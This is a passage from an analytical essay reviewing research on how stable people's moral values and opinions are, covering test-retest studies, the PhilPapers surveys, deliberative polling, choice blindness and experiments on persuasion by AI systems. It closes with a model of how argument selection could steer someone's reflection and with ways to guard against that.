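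Rehren compared several studies using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The correlations between people's earlier and later scores in these five areas ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 after 37 days in one sample, and from 0.68 to 0.73 after two and a half years in another. If all the change in the 37-day sample had been permanent and had continued at the same rate, a correlation of 0.71 would have fallen to about 0.2 over the longer interval. The comparison is rough, because the samples differed and a third one gave correlations of only 0.46 to 0.75 after a month. But it suggests that much of the change in people's answers comes and goes within weeks.

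Rehren's own study points the same way. 241 people judged six dilemmas three times, about a week apart. On a typical dilemma, 14 per cent moved to the opposite side of the scale between the first two sessions. That is similar to the 13 to 20 per cent who did so on the questionnaire after two and a half years. (The research also appears in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*)

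After a shift, people also tended to move part of the way back. Rehren compared each person's shift between the first two sessions with their shift between the last two and found a slope of −0.39. The slope would be −0.5 if everyone had a fixed position and each answer added fresh noise, and 0 if every shift lasted and was unrelated to the next. In a simple model that combines noise and lasting shifts, the lasting part accounts for 1 − 2 × 0.39, or about 22 per cent, of the variance in weekly shifts. The slope on the questionnaire was −0.32, which gives about 36 per cent over a year.

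This mildly supports the view that reflection ends near the values it starts from, since a person who contradicts her old answers may still hold the same values. It also means that a single measurement is a poor record of someone's starting priorities, and an average of several would be better. But short-term fluctuations can hide a slow drift. In the earlier model of drift, a steady push too small to notice in any one round eventually moved an unanchored person a long way.

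### Predicting one's own values

People also make predictions about how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of Schwartz's ten values. Some then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds looking ahead and 40-year-olds looking back were describing the same decade of life.

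At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50. It was larger for values (regression coefficient −0.46) than for personality (−0.14). Quoidbach and his co-authors called this the end of history illusion, because people seem to think they have finally become who they will always be.

Jarrett (2013), in *The "End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the paper relied on people's memories of their past selves instead of data on actual change, and older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, Quoidbach and his co-authors had a partial answer from a separate survey of 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, roughly a decade apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where a higher number means less change. Agreement between present and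 remembered personality was 0.51, and between present and predicted personality it was 0.65. So people seem to remember the amount of change about right and to predict too little. Nobody ran the same check for values. The comparison also involves different decades, and the one the 40-year-olds remembered may have been more eventful than the one the 30-year-olds were about to have.

Berreby, writing for the website Big Think, reports an objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. One of the studies asked people whether they would still have the same best friend and the same favourite food, hobby, music and type of holiday in ten years. Suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of changing, independently of the others. The best answer to each question is then "the same", even though a person should expect two changes on average and has a 92 per cent chance of at least one. Someone who answers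 "the same" to all five questions may therefore still believe that some of her answers will turn out wrong.

The objection also applies to the ratings of values. Suppose a woman's rating of security is equally likely to rise or fall by one point over the next decade. Her best single guess is today's rating, so she predicts no change. In ten years, she will remember a change of one point. The study would count her as an example of the illusion even though she made no mistake.

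Quoidbach and his co-authors had tried to deal with this by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change. The gap appeared again, but the question was about the whole person rather than their values, and it relied entirely on memory.

Whichever side is right, a person's forecast that her values won't change is weak evidence that reflection would end near them. If the illusion is real, she is underestimating how much they will change. If Ellenberg is right, her forecast may only mean that, like the random walker, she doesn't know which way she will go. Gloor's convictions are partly predictions of this kind, so people may form them too confidently. Still, the studies covered ten years of ordinary life, and someone might predict the results of her own careful thinking better than the effects of events such as divorce.

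### Philosophers eleven years later

Professional philosophers spend much more time than most people examining arguments about ethics. The online database PhilPapers surveyed them in 2009 and 2020 and compared the answers of those who responded both times. The table shows this comparison for five ethical questions. "Other" includes people who skipped the question or chose a combination of views.

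| Question | 2009 (%) | 2020 (%) | Share who changed their answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trolley problem | Switch 74.8, don't switch 6.2, other 19.0 | 67.4, 10.7, 21.9 | 7 to 58% |
| Normative ethics | Deontology 22.8, consequentialism 29.4, virtue ethics 16.0, other 31.8 | 20.8, 23.7, 18.7, 36.8 | 8 to 100% |
| Are there moral facts? | Realism 54.9, anti-realism 30.6, other 14.5 | 56.4, 27.6, 16.0 | 3 to 89% |
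| Are moral judgements beliefs? | Yes 69.1, no 16.6, other 14.3 | 62.9, 18.7, 18.4 | 6 to 68% |
| Do moral judgements motivate by themselves? | Yes 34.7, no 34.7, other 30.6 | 32.6, 32.6, 34.8 | 4 to 100% |

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the second row, deontologists judge acts by duties and rules, consequentialists by their results, and virtue ethicists by the character the acts express. The first two rows matter most here because a philosopher can change her mind about whether moral facts exist without changing what she values.

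The totals hardly change. PhilPapers also calculates a "swing" for each answer, which adjusts for cases where all the answers to a question rise or fall together. Most swings among the returning philosophers were under 2 percentage points, and the survey's organisers think this tends to confirm that philosophers seldom change their views.

But a swing is a net figure, so it is zero if 20 deontologists become consequentialists and 20 consequentialists become deontologists. I calculated the last column of the table from the totals alone. On normative ethics, at least 8 per cent of these philosophers must have changed their answer, but the totals would be the same if all of them had. The true share is surely much closer to 8 than to 100, since these philosophers have published and taught their views. To find it, we would need to compare each person's two answers.

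Some of the changes are also smaller than they seem. Consequentialism fell by 5.7 points, but "other" rose by 5.0, and the 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several views at once. A consequentialist who ticked a second theory in 2020 may have held the same views in 2009.

### The order of two cases

The 2020 survey added a second trolley case. This time the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Among philosophers who picked one of the two main answers to the original case, 89 per cent would switch the trolley if they met that case before the footbridge, but only 78 per cent if they met the footbridge first. (One of the survey's tables labels these figures the other way round, but the text and a more detailed table agree on this direction.)

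The effect was clear only among people who wouldn't push the man. Of those, 16.5 per cent also refused to switch when they saw the footbridge case second, compared with 32.9 per cent when they saw it first. A philosopher who has just refused to kill one person to save five may feel she should refuse again, while one who has already approved of switching seems to find it easier to treat the footbridge as different. Both are trying to be consistent, but their final views depend on which case they judged first.

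Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman had already found order effects on this pair of cases among professional philosophers, in 2012 and again in 2015. They state their conclusion in the title of the 2015 paper, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. Theoretical arguments for path dependence, such as Sobel's, rely on an imagined person who samples whole lives, but in these studies the order of two short questions was enough to affect philosophers' judgments.

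The order effect may explain the largest change among the returning philosophers, which was the move away from switching the trolley. The 2009 survey had no footbridge question. If half of the philosophers in 2020 saw the footbridge question first, that alone would have lowered the share willing to switch from about 89 to 83 per cent. Among the returning philosophers who picked one of the two answers, the share fell by a similar amount, from 92 to 86 per cent. The added question may therefore have changed these answers more than eleven years of thought did. This isn't proof, because the order figures come from everyone who answered in 2020, not only from those who returned.

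Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that experiments which show different versions to different people can't accurately measure framing effects. The 12-point gap and the swings both have this weakness. The gap means that at least 12 per cent of these philosophers would have answered differently in the other order, but the share could be higher if the order pushed some of them in opposite directions.

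The survey's organisers tested nine more pairs of questions that seemed likely to influence each other, including the pair on the footbridge case and normative ethics, and found no significant order effects after correcting for the number of tests. Seeing the footbridge case first had no detectable effect on whether philosophers called themselves consequentialists. An order effect in a single sitting also may not last. A philosopher who noticed it could reconsider both cases and reach the same view whichever she started with, but only a follow-up would show whether she does.

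### Age, events, peers or reflection

Panels record how people's values change, but not why. People in a panel grow older and live through events at the same time, and researchers can only partly separate the two effects by following people of different ages over the same years. Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014), in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, describe two rival hypotheses for their nine-year panel of middle-aged adults, one that adults' values stay much the same and the other that they keep changing in response to new events and experiences. They also suggest that deeply ingrained values may be more stable than values that serve as means to something else, which is close to what must be true if reflection ends near the values it starts from. Neither the hypotheses nor the suggestion mentions reasoning, although a bereavement, for example, might change a person's values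 by making her think.

Rehren looked for signs that people changed their judgements for reasons. Changes made for good reasons should last, but people often went back to their earlier judgements. People who say they are willing to consider evidence against their beliefs should change more often, but scores on a questionnaire about this willingness didn't predict changes. Rehren points out that these results can't rule reasons out, because somebody may change her mind for a good reason one week and find a better reason to change it back the next.

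Consequentialism had a swing of −4.0 points among returning philosophers, but less than a point in comparable departments as a whole, because new people had joined. A survey that compared only the departments would have missed most of the change among the returning philosophers. Their colleagues could also have influenced them, through fashion as much as through argument.

Comparing specialists with other philosophers doesn't show whether reflection changed the specialists' values. In 2020, 41 per cent of applied ethicists who gave one of the main answers thought it was fine to eat meat and other animal products, compared with 55 per cent of other philosophers. Years of thinking about animals may have changed the ethicists' minds, or people who already worried about animals may have been more likely to become ethicists. This kind of selection can be strong. Among philosophers of religion,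 78 per cent are theists, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers, and many of those theists presumably believed in God before they chose the subject.

Values could change more during reflection than they do in panels. Someone who went to reflect in Gloor's mansion would get away from advertisers, colleagues and bad luck, which can change people's values, but would also leave behind the family, church and profession that hold values in place. Rehren suggests that future research have people read arguments against one of their judgements between two waves of a panel, to see whether it changes more than the judgements they read nothing about.

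## Balanced discussion compared with arguments chosen to persuade

Between two surveys, the members of a panel hear whatever they happen to encounter in their daily lives. In other studies, researchers control what people hear, either trying to present every side fairly or pushing in one direction. Comparing these two kinds of study gives some idea of how much the pushing changes people's views beyond the change that reasons would produce anyway.

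### A weekend of balanced discussion

A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample of people on public questions, brings them together to discuss those questions, and then surveys them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions over the same period but received no briefing and did not join the discussions.

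The organisers tried hard not to influence participants' opinions. Their briefing booklet gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each of 47 proposals, and experts with opposing views and a non-partisan committee checked it. Participants talked in groups of about 13, led by moderators trained to hide their own opinions, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Nobody had to vote in public or reach a shared conclusion. At the end, each person privately rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). More than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

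Republicans and Democrats began sharply divided on 26 of the proposals. These are some of the largest shifts.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let fewer refugees settle in the US | Republican | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republican | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republican | 23% | 62% |
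| Give every newborn child a government savings bond | Democratic | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democratic | 82% | 59% |

Most shifts were smaller. Across the 26 proposals, Republicans' average rating moved by about 1.1 points out of 10 and Democrats' by about 0.7, counting movement in either direction. The control group hardly changed. The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 proposals.

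People who had answered 0 or 10 could only move towards the middle, so some of them would have given more moderate answers just by filling in the form twice. But on all 26 proposals, the gap between the two parties' most extreme members narrowed significantly more in Dallas than in the control group.

The material was balanced, but opinions on immigration shifted markedly in immigrants' favour and opinions on the economy shifted to the right. Fishkin and his co-authors had expected partisans to move because many had only ever heard their own side's arguments. A fair hearing would then most help whichever side had the better arguments that people hadn't heard. Some participants also talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. A story told in person may persuade people more than a paragraph in a booklet, and no committee can balance such stories in advance. In earlier deliberative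 polls, people who received the information without the discussion changed their opinions little or not at all.

So opinions can shift a lot without anybody steering the discussion or changing their values. The Democrats who turned against the savings bond and the higher minimum wage worried about the national debt and about imposing one wage on places with very different costs. A woman whose first priority is a fair start for poor children could stop supporting the bond because she now thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. Her goal would be the same, just as Fred still wanted the diamond after he learned which box it was in.

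The refugee question is harder to interpret. Suppose a man hears someone in his group describe what deportation did to her cousin's family. He may have learned a fact about deportation, or he may have started to care about people he used to ignore, and either would lower his rating. A questionnaire about values, given before and after the weekend, would help separate the two. The closest measure in the published results is a 0–100 rating of how warmly people felt towards the other party, which rose by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. Both groups had started at about 20, so they still felt fairly cold after the weekend.

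### Ten months later

The organisers questioned both groups again in July 2020. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Area | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later | Share of the shift that remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
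| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |

The three large shifts had mostly gone, and the shift on health care was small to begin with. The weekend's effect on these scores seems to disappear when they are compared with how the control group's scores changed over the same ten months.

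This return to old opinions may not support the view that people end near where they started, because the participants had gone home to their usual friends and news sources during an exceptionally bitter election campaign. Their surroundings, which included campaign messages that professionals had chosen to win votes, pulled them back much as the anchor does in the drift model. If outside steering caused the return, it is no better evidence about unsteered reflection than a move away from their old opinions would have been.

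One difference between the groups did last. Shortly before the election, 59.5 per cent of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Part of this difference existed from the start, because the participants were better educated than the control group and already held somewhat more liberal views. To allow for such differences, Fishkin and his co-authors used the control group to predict how people with given characteristics would vote. Participants with moderate policy views were still more likely to choose Biden than predicted.

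Their explanation is that the weekend made people more politically engaged. Ten months later, participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about who controlled Congress, and were more likely to think their own opinions were worth hearing. If that is right, a discussion can change how much a person keeps thinking even when the opinions she formed there fade. She could then eventually reach different views than she otherwise would have, even if a survey at ten months shows that she has returned to her original opinions.

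### Attacks on a value

Political campaigners mostly attack policies, but Bernard and colleagues tested a direct attack on a value. They had people read a message against equality, one of the values that Maio and Olson thought most people hold without having arguments for them, and then measured how important equality was to the readers. The experiments also tested *inoculation*, the idea that practice in defending a belief protects it against later attacks, as a vaccine protects against disease.

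Participants who worked out answers to arguments against equality were better able to resist the message against it, as were those who thought of their own reasons to support equality. A second experiment compared working out answers with just reading reasons for or against equality. Both helped, and people who did both resisted the message best. The preparation seems to have worked by making people argue back more as they read the message.

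Having participants think about objections to a value and answer them protects the value from manipulation, and it is fairly close to ordinary reflection. A person who had done this for each of her priorities would probably be harder to persuade to change them. But people who have practised answering criticism of equality may resist good criticisms as well as bad ones. An experimenter could test this by giving people prepared in this way two arguments against equality, one sound and one with an obvious flaw. If the preparation improves their reasoning, it should reduce the effect of the flawed argument much more than that of the sound one.

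Whoever does the inoculating also chooses which value to protect. A cult could train its members to answer objections to obedience, and they would hold on to obedience for the same reason Bernard's participants held on to equality. Outside pressure would keep their values close to where they were during the training.

### Defending a view one never held

Researchers can change what people say they believe without giving them any arguments. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale.

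The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper over part of the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had rated "surveillance ought to be forbidden" a 2 now saw that 2 beside "surveillance ought to be permitted". The experimenter asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which had been reversed.

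Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversals of principles and 50 per cent of those on current issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their own answer at least once, according to all three judges, who didn't know which answers the researchers had reversed. The missed reversals moved answers an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even when people had given the most extreme rating possible, they missed the reversal nearly a third of the time.

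Lund researchers call this *choice blindness*. The people in the study may still have had moral views, since they were explaining a form they had filled in themselves a few minutes earlier and had good reason to trust. A woman who sees her own pen mark beside a statement may look for the reasons she must have had, and find some, because most moral questions have respectable arguments on both sides. Her answer shows that she can argue for either side, but not whether she would act on either.

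Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a person's most important commitments are the best protected. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at catching the reversals. In *Correction of manipulated responses in the choice blindness paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) examined what predicted whether participants would notice changes to their answers. Participants corrected 58.4 per cent of the changes. They were more likely to correct a change when their original rating had been extreme, but not when the attitude was more central to them or they were more committed to it.

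A false record of people's own answers can also change what they later believe. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found this with political opinions in two experiments, reported in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. An earlier conference paper, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, reports that the changes were still present after about a week. They were most prominent among participants who could explain the false answers as freely as they liked. This fits what Maio and Olson found when students wrote about their values, since in both cases people seem to have been moved by reasons they produced themselves.

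This creates a problem for using a record of someone's starting priorities as an anchor. Suppose Nadia had stored her starting view, 65 units for relief, with an adviser who later told her it had been 35. She might well explain why 35 was right, come to believe it, and then correct every departure from it, even though it wasn't her starting view.

### Persuasive AI systems

AI systems can now argue with many people at once, so researchers can measure how far a skilled, tireless persuader can sway them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

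In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal on a 0–100 scale, had a text conversation with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. An earlier paper by Hackenburg and others, published in *Science* in 2025, found that supplying information was the best strategy and that conversations with more checkable factual claims tend to persuade more. The researchers therefore instructed the AI systems to argue by giving information.

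The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the topics by vote, and the researchers paid them to study the topics beforehand.

| Persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group (points) | AI systems' lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
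| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted people's views by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

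Speed and volume seem to explain most of the lead. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

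In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI system by about 21p.

These experiments changed people's opinions and small donations, but nobody tested whether they changed people's values. Someone who already cared about children's welfare might give more just because they had learned what 50p can buy. The policy questions have the same weakness as those in Dallas, so a 13-point shift in opinion on a policy does not show an equal shift in what people care about.

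Most of the movement also wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

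A remaining shift of 1.9 points is small, but people may talk to AI systems many times. If these shifts added up, six conversations would move someone more than 11 points. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether they do. The remaining effect might instead stop growing after the first conversation or two.

The comparison with Dallas is rough, because the people, topics and methods all differed. Over the 26 divisive proposals, the weekend of balanced discussion moved Republicans by the equivalent of 11 points out of 100 and Democrats by 7. The AI systems moved people by 13 points on topics that the debaters had picked as easy to argue. Balanced discussion and deliberate persuasion therefore produced changes of about the same size, and most of each change disappeared within a year. However, the AI systems took 14 minutes instead of a weekend, and they moved people towards a conclusion that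 somebody else had assigned.

### How much selection could do

The conversations lasted only minutes, and the persuaders hadn't searched for the arguments that would work best on each listener. A longer and more careful selection of arguments could have a much larger effect, as a simple model shows.

Suppose each argument Ruth reads about eating fish shifts her view by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Positive numbers are shifts towards eating fish. If she reads 20 arguments that nobody has selected, her total shift, like the random walker's, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5.

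Now suppose the advertising agency chooses each argument from a new batch of 100 candidates, picking the one that will move her furthest towards eating fish. The strongest argument in a batch moves her by about 2.5 on average, so 20 arguments chosen this way move her by about 50.

| How the agency chooses each of the 20 arguments | Average shift | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0 | 4.5 |
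| The stronger of 2 | 11 | 3.7 |
| At random, but only from those that favour fish | 16 | 2.7 |
| The strongest of 10 | 31 | 2.6 |
| The strongest of 100 | 50 | 1.9 |

Even weak selection matters. A friend who reads two articles and always passes on the better one moves Ruth by 11, more than twice the standard deviation for random reading. Heavier selection has diminishing returns. Searching 1,000 candidates for each argument instead of 100 would add only about 15.

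The last column shows why agreement across runs can be misleading. Under heavy selection, Ruth would end in almost the same place every time, even though the agency used different arguments in each run. Left alone, she would end in many different places. Somebody who ran her reflection ten times and found ten matching endpoints might conclude that she had discovered what she really valued, when the endpoints matched because the agency had chosen arguments that led there.

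A shift of 50 is much too high for real people, for several reasons.

In the model, the agency knows exactly how each argument will affect Ruth. If the agency's predictions correlate with the real effects at only 0.3, the shift falls from 50 to 15 (0.3 × 50).

It also assumes an endless supply of different arguments. To choose 20 times from a new set of 100 each time, the agency needs 2,000 arguments. If it has a single pool of 100 and uses the best 20, the shift is about 28.

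Real arguments also do not simply add up, because the tenth article in favour of fish will mostly repeat the first nine. If each argument has 80 per cent of the effect of the one before, the total falls to about 12. The persuasion experiments give some support for an adjustment like this, since the unrestricted AI systems made about three times as many factual claims as the restricted ones but moved people's views only about 1.4 times as far.

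Finally, Ruth has no way to resist in this model. She doesn't notice that all her reading supports the same side, doesn't look for replies, and never drifts back toward her starting point. If she moved back by a tenth of her distance from that point each round, the shift would be about 22.

Several of these limits would apply at once. If the agency predicts poorly and the effects of arguments fade, it moves Ruth only about 3.7 units. But fading also reduces the spread from random reading, to a standard deviation of about 1.7, so even this weak agency influences where she ends up about twice as much as chance does. The exact numbers mean little, since nobody has measured the effects of 2,000 arguments on one person. Selection outweighs chance because its effects all point the same way, while the effects of unselected arguments largely cancel.

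### Protecting a reflection

A person who wants to reflect without being steered could restrict who selects her material. The organisers in Dallas did this by having a committee of people with opposing views check the briefing. That protects participants against either side's tricks, but it balances only the views that committee members hold. A British committee in the 1780s with members from every political faction might have included nobody who agreed with Jeremy Bentham about decriminalising homosexual acts. Its briefing would then have looked balanced to every member while keeping readers within the opinions of their time.

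Having two persuaders argue against each other may help for the same reason. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides use AI systems, the companies that build them could affect the result by deciding which positions the systems will argue for.

Labelling messages as AI-written is easy but probably not enough. The cited research hasn't found that these labels make messages less persuasive.

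Screening arguments for accuracy would help more, especially since people in the experiments were so bad at spotting false claims. But the agency could move Ruth just as far with true arguments chosen to persuade her. Screening for that kind of selection too would require examining how an argument persuades her.

Suppose 100 arguments could change Ruth's mind, of which 80 are good and 20 exploit a weakness such as her fear of seeming unkind. A screen blocks nine in ten of the manipulative arguments and, by mistake, one in ten of the good ones. She then sees 72 good arguments and 2 manipulative ones, which seems acceptable. But an agency that can produce arguments easily might write 2,000 manipulative ones instead of 20. The same screen would let 200 of them through, almost three for every good argument. To let only 2 through, it would have to block 99.9 per cent of them, and a screen that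 strict would probably also block many good arguments. The agency could also study which of its arguments get through and write more like those.

A screen that rejected arguments based on how far they moved people would put the most life-changing good arguments at greatest risk. It would block an abolitionist pamphlet that persuaded a slave-owner to free his slaves and give up his income. To his friends, the pamphlet would look very much like something that had taken over his mind.

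A better test might be to tell the person how the argument worked on her and see whether she still accepts it. Someone who learned about the glued slip would presumably withdraw her defence of surveillance. If Ruth learned that the agency had selected only a fifth of the evidence, she would probably want to read the rest. An abolitionist could explain how his pamphlet worked without weakening it. The test fails when an argument has changed the standards the person uses to judge explanations, as with Carlsmith's novel, whose readers think it has helped them see more clearly.

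She could also refuse to adopt any view that would stop her listening to others. This rule would exclude some of the bad meta-preferences on Wei Dai's list, such as having no interest in arguments against one's moral beliefs. But a view could recommend listening to critics and still make every critic seem ridiculous.

Limits on speed and volume have some experimental support. When the AI systems had to write at human speed and length, they were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, but they still moved people nearly 10 points. A limit on volume also cuts off useful information along with the pressure. People who talked to the slower systems rated the arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points out of 100 on each.

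Waiting has a similar drawback. If people had acted only on opinions that lasted ten months, they would have ignored most of what the AI systems persuaded them of, and most of what they concluded in Dallas after hearing both sides. An opinion may fade because it was never well supported, or because the person has forgotten the reasons and gone back to friends who disagree. A person who waits should therefore reread the arguments, preferably from both sides, just before deciding which opinion to keep.

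Several independent reflections would reveal some kinds of steering if different people chose the material for each. Ten runs with the same agency would reach similar conclusions, as they did in the model. If one run used material from the agency and another used material from an animal charity that selected just as heavily, Ruth's two conclusions would be about 100 units apart, while two runs with unselected reading would typically differ by about 6. She could tell from the size of the gap how much her conclusion depended on who chose her reading.

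A deliberative poll could similarly ask several committees to write separate briefings on the same proposals, then assign the briefings to its small groups at random. If people's ratings moved by similar amounts whichever briefing they received, the choice of committee would have made little difference. Opinions might still revert within a year, and the committees might all have missed the same argument.
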